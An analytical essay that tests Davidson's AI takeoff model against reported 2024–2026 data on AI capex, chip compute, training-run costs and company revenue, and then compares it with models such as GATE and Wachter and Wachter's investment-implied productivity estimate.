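According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous rate of 92%. This rate includes improvements in the chips, which Davidson's 22% leaves out. In the model, FLOP per dollar initially doubles about every three years after wake-up. Including this improvement adds 23 percentage points to Davidson's rate, so the computing power bought each year would grow at about 45%, half the actual rate.

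The largest training runs have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or 161% a year continuously compounded. In the model, the training budget grows at 94% or 97% a year after wake-up, depending on whether one uses Davidson's 72% or 75% for growth in the training fraction. Cheaper computing adds 23 points, so training compute grows at 117–120% a year.

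Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, but the compute used gives a rough idea. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. *GATE* lists Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000 and about 3e22 FLOP a year, so a dollar buys about 1e18 FLOP a year. If chips last four years and always run at full speed, Grok 4 used up about $125 million worth of them. Real runs reach perhaps a third to a half of full speed and also need networking, buildings and power, so several hundred million dollars is more likely. Google's PaLM cost about $10 million three years earlier, which implies growth of very roughly 115% a year.

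Later runs have probably cost more, but this estimate is far below Davidson's $5 billion, so it can't show whether investors would pay for runs above that level. Company budgets are more informative. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, but a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing could afford a $5 billion run.

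Revenue has risen quickly too. Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since reaching an annual rate of $1 billion.

| Quantity | Growth | Continuous rate | Nearest rate in the model after wake-up |
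|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four companies, 2024–2026 | 2.9-fold in two years | 54% | 22% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 92% | 45% |
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 161% | 117–120% |
| Cost of the largest known runs, 2022–2025 | about 3-fold a year | about 115% | 94–97% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold a year | 110% | none |
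| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold a year | 139% | none |
| OpenAI's revenue, to early 2026 | 3.4-fold a year | 122% | none |
| Anthropic's revenue, year to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | 250% | none |

### Why the comparison with 22% is loose

Capex covers much more than chips. Some of it goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), and the totals also include warehouses and offices (Wachter and Wachter, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026). But the totals leave out many buyers. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller data centre companies spent another $38 billion in 2025.

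Price rises are a further problem, because dollars in Davidson's model stand for a quantity of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. This supports Davidson's expectation that supply would limit computing after wake-up, but it also means part of the extra spending probably bought no extra chips.

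The 22% also applies to spending on all chips, including those in phones and cars, so spending on AI chips could grow about three times as fast without contradicting Davidson's figure. Suppose spending on AI chips grows at about 70% (the 92% growth in computing power minus 23 points for better chips) and spending on all other chips grows at 6%, the industry's rate before wake-up. Total spending then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of spending. That average is about 9% if AI chips make up 5% of the total, 22% if they make up a quarter, and 38% if they make up half.

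Some of the growth in AI chips also comes from manufacturers switching production from other chips. Davidson counts this under the training fraction, which grows at 72–75% after wake-up. But more AI chips don't necessarily mean larger training runs because, according to Epoch AI, companies other than the frontier developers probably own most AI computing capacity.

### Wake-up, revenue or economic growth?

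World output normally grows at about 3% a year. Even if AI had already doubled that rate, economic growth would account for only 6 of the 54 percentage points of growth in capex. Inflation would explain a few more, and the rest would have to come from companies spending a larger share of world output.

US growth shows no such doubling. Wachter and Wachter report that real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.2% higher than a year earlier, and that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the increase. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI proves useful, whereas the investment loop depends on the AI's own output.

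The timing looks more like wake-up. Capex at the five largest companies was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. When Wachter and Wachter wrote, forecasts for 2026 totaled $755 billion. The computing power of AI chips sold surged a year before capex did, growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says this surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which fits Davidson's suggestion that impressive demonstrations might attract investment.

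In the simulation, however, spending switches to a steady growth rate. Actual capex growth rose from 41% in 2024 to 52% in 2025 and is forecast to reach 68% in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from AI's rising share of capex. When that share was small, slow growth in spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services hid fast growth in AI spending.

Reinvested AI revenue can't explain how the rise began. As late as December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Such a company needs outside money to expand. The large technology companies could pay from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, a source Davidson doesn't mention, but those profits may no longer be enough. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*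 showed capital spending at the five largest companies on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

By late 2026, revenue mattered more. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing was a little under 60% of its revenue, so customer payments could have covered it. But the company had an operating loss of $567 million, and Fortune reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments. That is 13 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is relying heavily on revenue it hasn't yet earned.

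Individual AI companies may therefore be starting to form a loop, in which they spend revenue on computing that brings in more revenue. In Davidson's model, this would appear only as a faster rise in the computing share. Investment so far fits wake-up best. Reinvested revenue is becoming more important, and the GWP loop has made no visible contribution.

### Revenue and the 6% trigger

Davidson's trigger for wake-up, 6% of cognitive tasks, corresponds to about $3 trillion a year, or $500 billion for each 1%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, about 2% of the $3 trillion. At $500 billion per 1%, it would represent only 0.14% of cognitive tasks.

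But revenue is a poor measure of what AI could readily automate, because organisations haven't yet handed over some of those tasks. Prices also tend to reflect competition and the cost of running AI, rather than the wages it could replace. In Davidson's example, if AI made therapy a hundred times more plentiful, the price would fall, so the industry's value would rise by much less than a hundredfold. Conversely, some customers pay for experiments or for work that nobody did before, which adds to revenue without automating an existing task.

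In 2023 Davidson used the size of the AI market as a rough guide to the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. Market estimates of $10–100 billion suggested a share below 1%, although AI's effect on GDP might exceed its market size. If that was about right, investment began to grow rapidly well before the model's trigger.

The model's compute estimates also place takeoff well in the future. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every two and a half years since 2020, as Davidson assumes, Grok 4's training run used about 2e27 effective FLOP. The 20% mark is at 1e32, nearly five orders of magnitude higher. Either investors acted on expectations long before AI could do much of the world's work, or Davidson's best guess for the training requirement is too high, or both, and we can't tell which from revenue.

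### Models that explain investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* replaces the wake-up switch with an imaginary social planner who foresees how AI will develop. The planner divides world output between consumption, computing, research and other capital to give households the most valuable consumption over time. Each extra unit of computing costs more when computing expands quickly, because the chip supply chain takes time to grow. The planner still invests heavily before AI produces much, because automating work sooner is so valuable.

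Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best investment for 2025 in the simulation was $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five largest technology companies spent. They explain that the figure is so large because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year.

Potlogea and Ho also made the planner undervalue research, to represent companies that can't capture all its benefits, but this barely changed the model's investment in 2025. When they added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. In GATE, then, doubt about AI's abilities holds back investment more than difficulty in profiting from research does. This only partly answers the objection to Davidson's model, because a planner acting for the whole world doesn't have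 to compete with rivals or persuade lenders. Potlogea and Ho can't say exactly why actual investment is so much lower.

GATE includes the investment loop, but expectations drive the early spending, and growth becomes a large source of funds later. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a more direct route from automation to chips, in which robots and AI do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials. The additional chips train and run better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. This adds to Davidson's original model, which gave chip factories no extra AI labour.

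*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains when reinvesting output makes growth accelerate. In its example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and reinvesting a tenth of the output increases the inputs by 1%. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, another 1% increase takes 4 units, so output must also have doubled to keep growth at 1%. If output has more than doubled, growth accelerates. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in robot technology raises output further. Scarce raw materials lower it.

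Davidson and colleagues estimate about an 80% chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They estimate that it could increase effective compute by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. But it would probably start last, because it needs advanced robots and each new factory takes years to build. If these estimates are right, automation could eventually expand computing without first enlarging the whole economy. Reinvestment is an assumption, though, and the calculation doesn't include a reason for factory owners to choose it.

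Wachter and Wachter reason in the opposite direction, from investment to the beliefs behind it. They assume that companies buy AI capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If AI becomes J times as productive, companies want J times as much capital. In a simplified version with no delays, they build all of it in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more years:

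total investment = K × (d + J − 1 + 3dJ)

K is the initial capital, which Wachter and Wachter put at $620 billion, and d is the share that wears out each year, 25%. They estimate total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives a J of about 2.7. Much of that total is a forecast of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, J would still be about 2.4.

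Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. They acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, or that companies may each be spending as if they will win a market they can't all win. The method shows what investors would have to believe for the spending to make sense, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in productivity.

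Investment in this model can rise before GDP does, because global investors supply as much capital as companies want at the required return. It can also fall, which Davidson's preset growth rates don't allow. If no further jump occurs, companies eventually need only to replace worn-out equipment, and annual spending settles at about $441 billion, well below the 2026 forecast.
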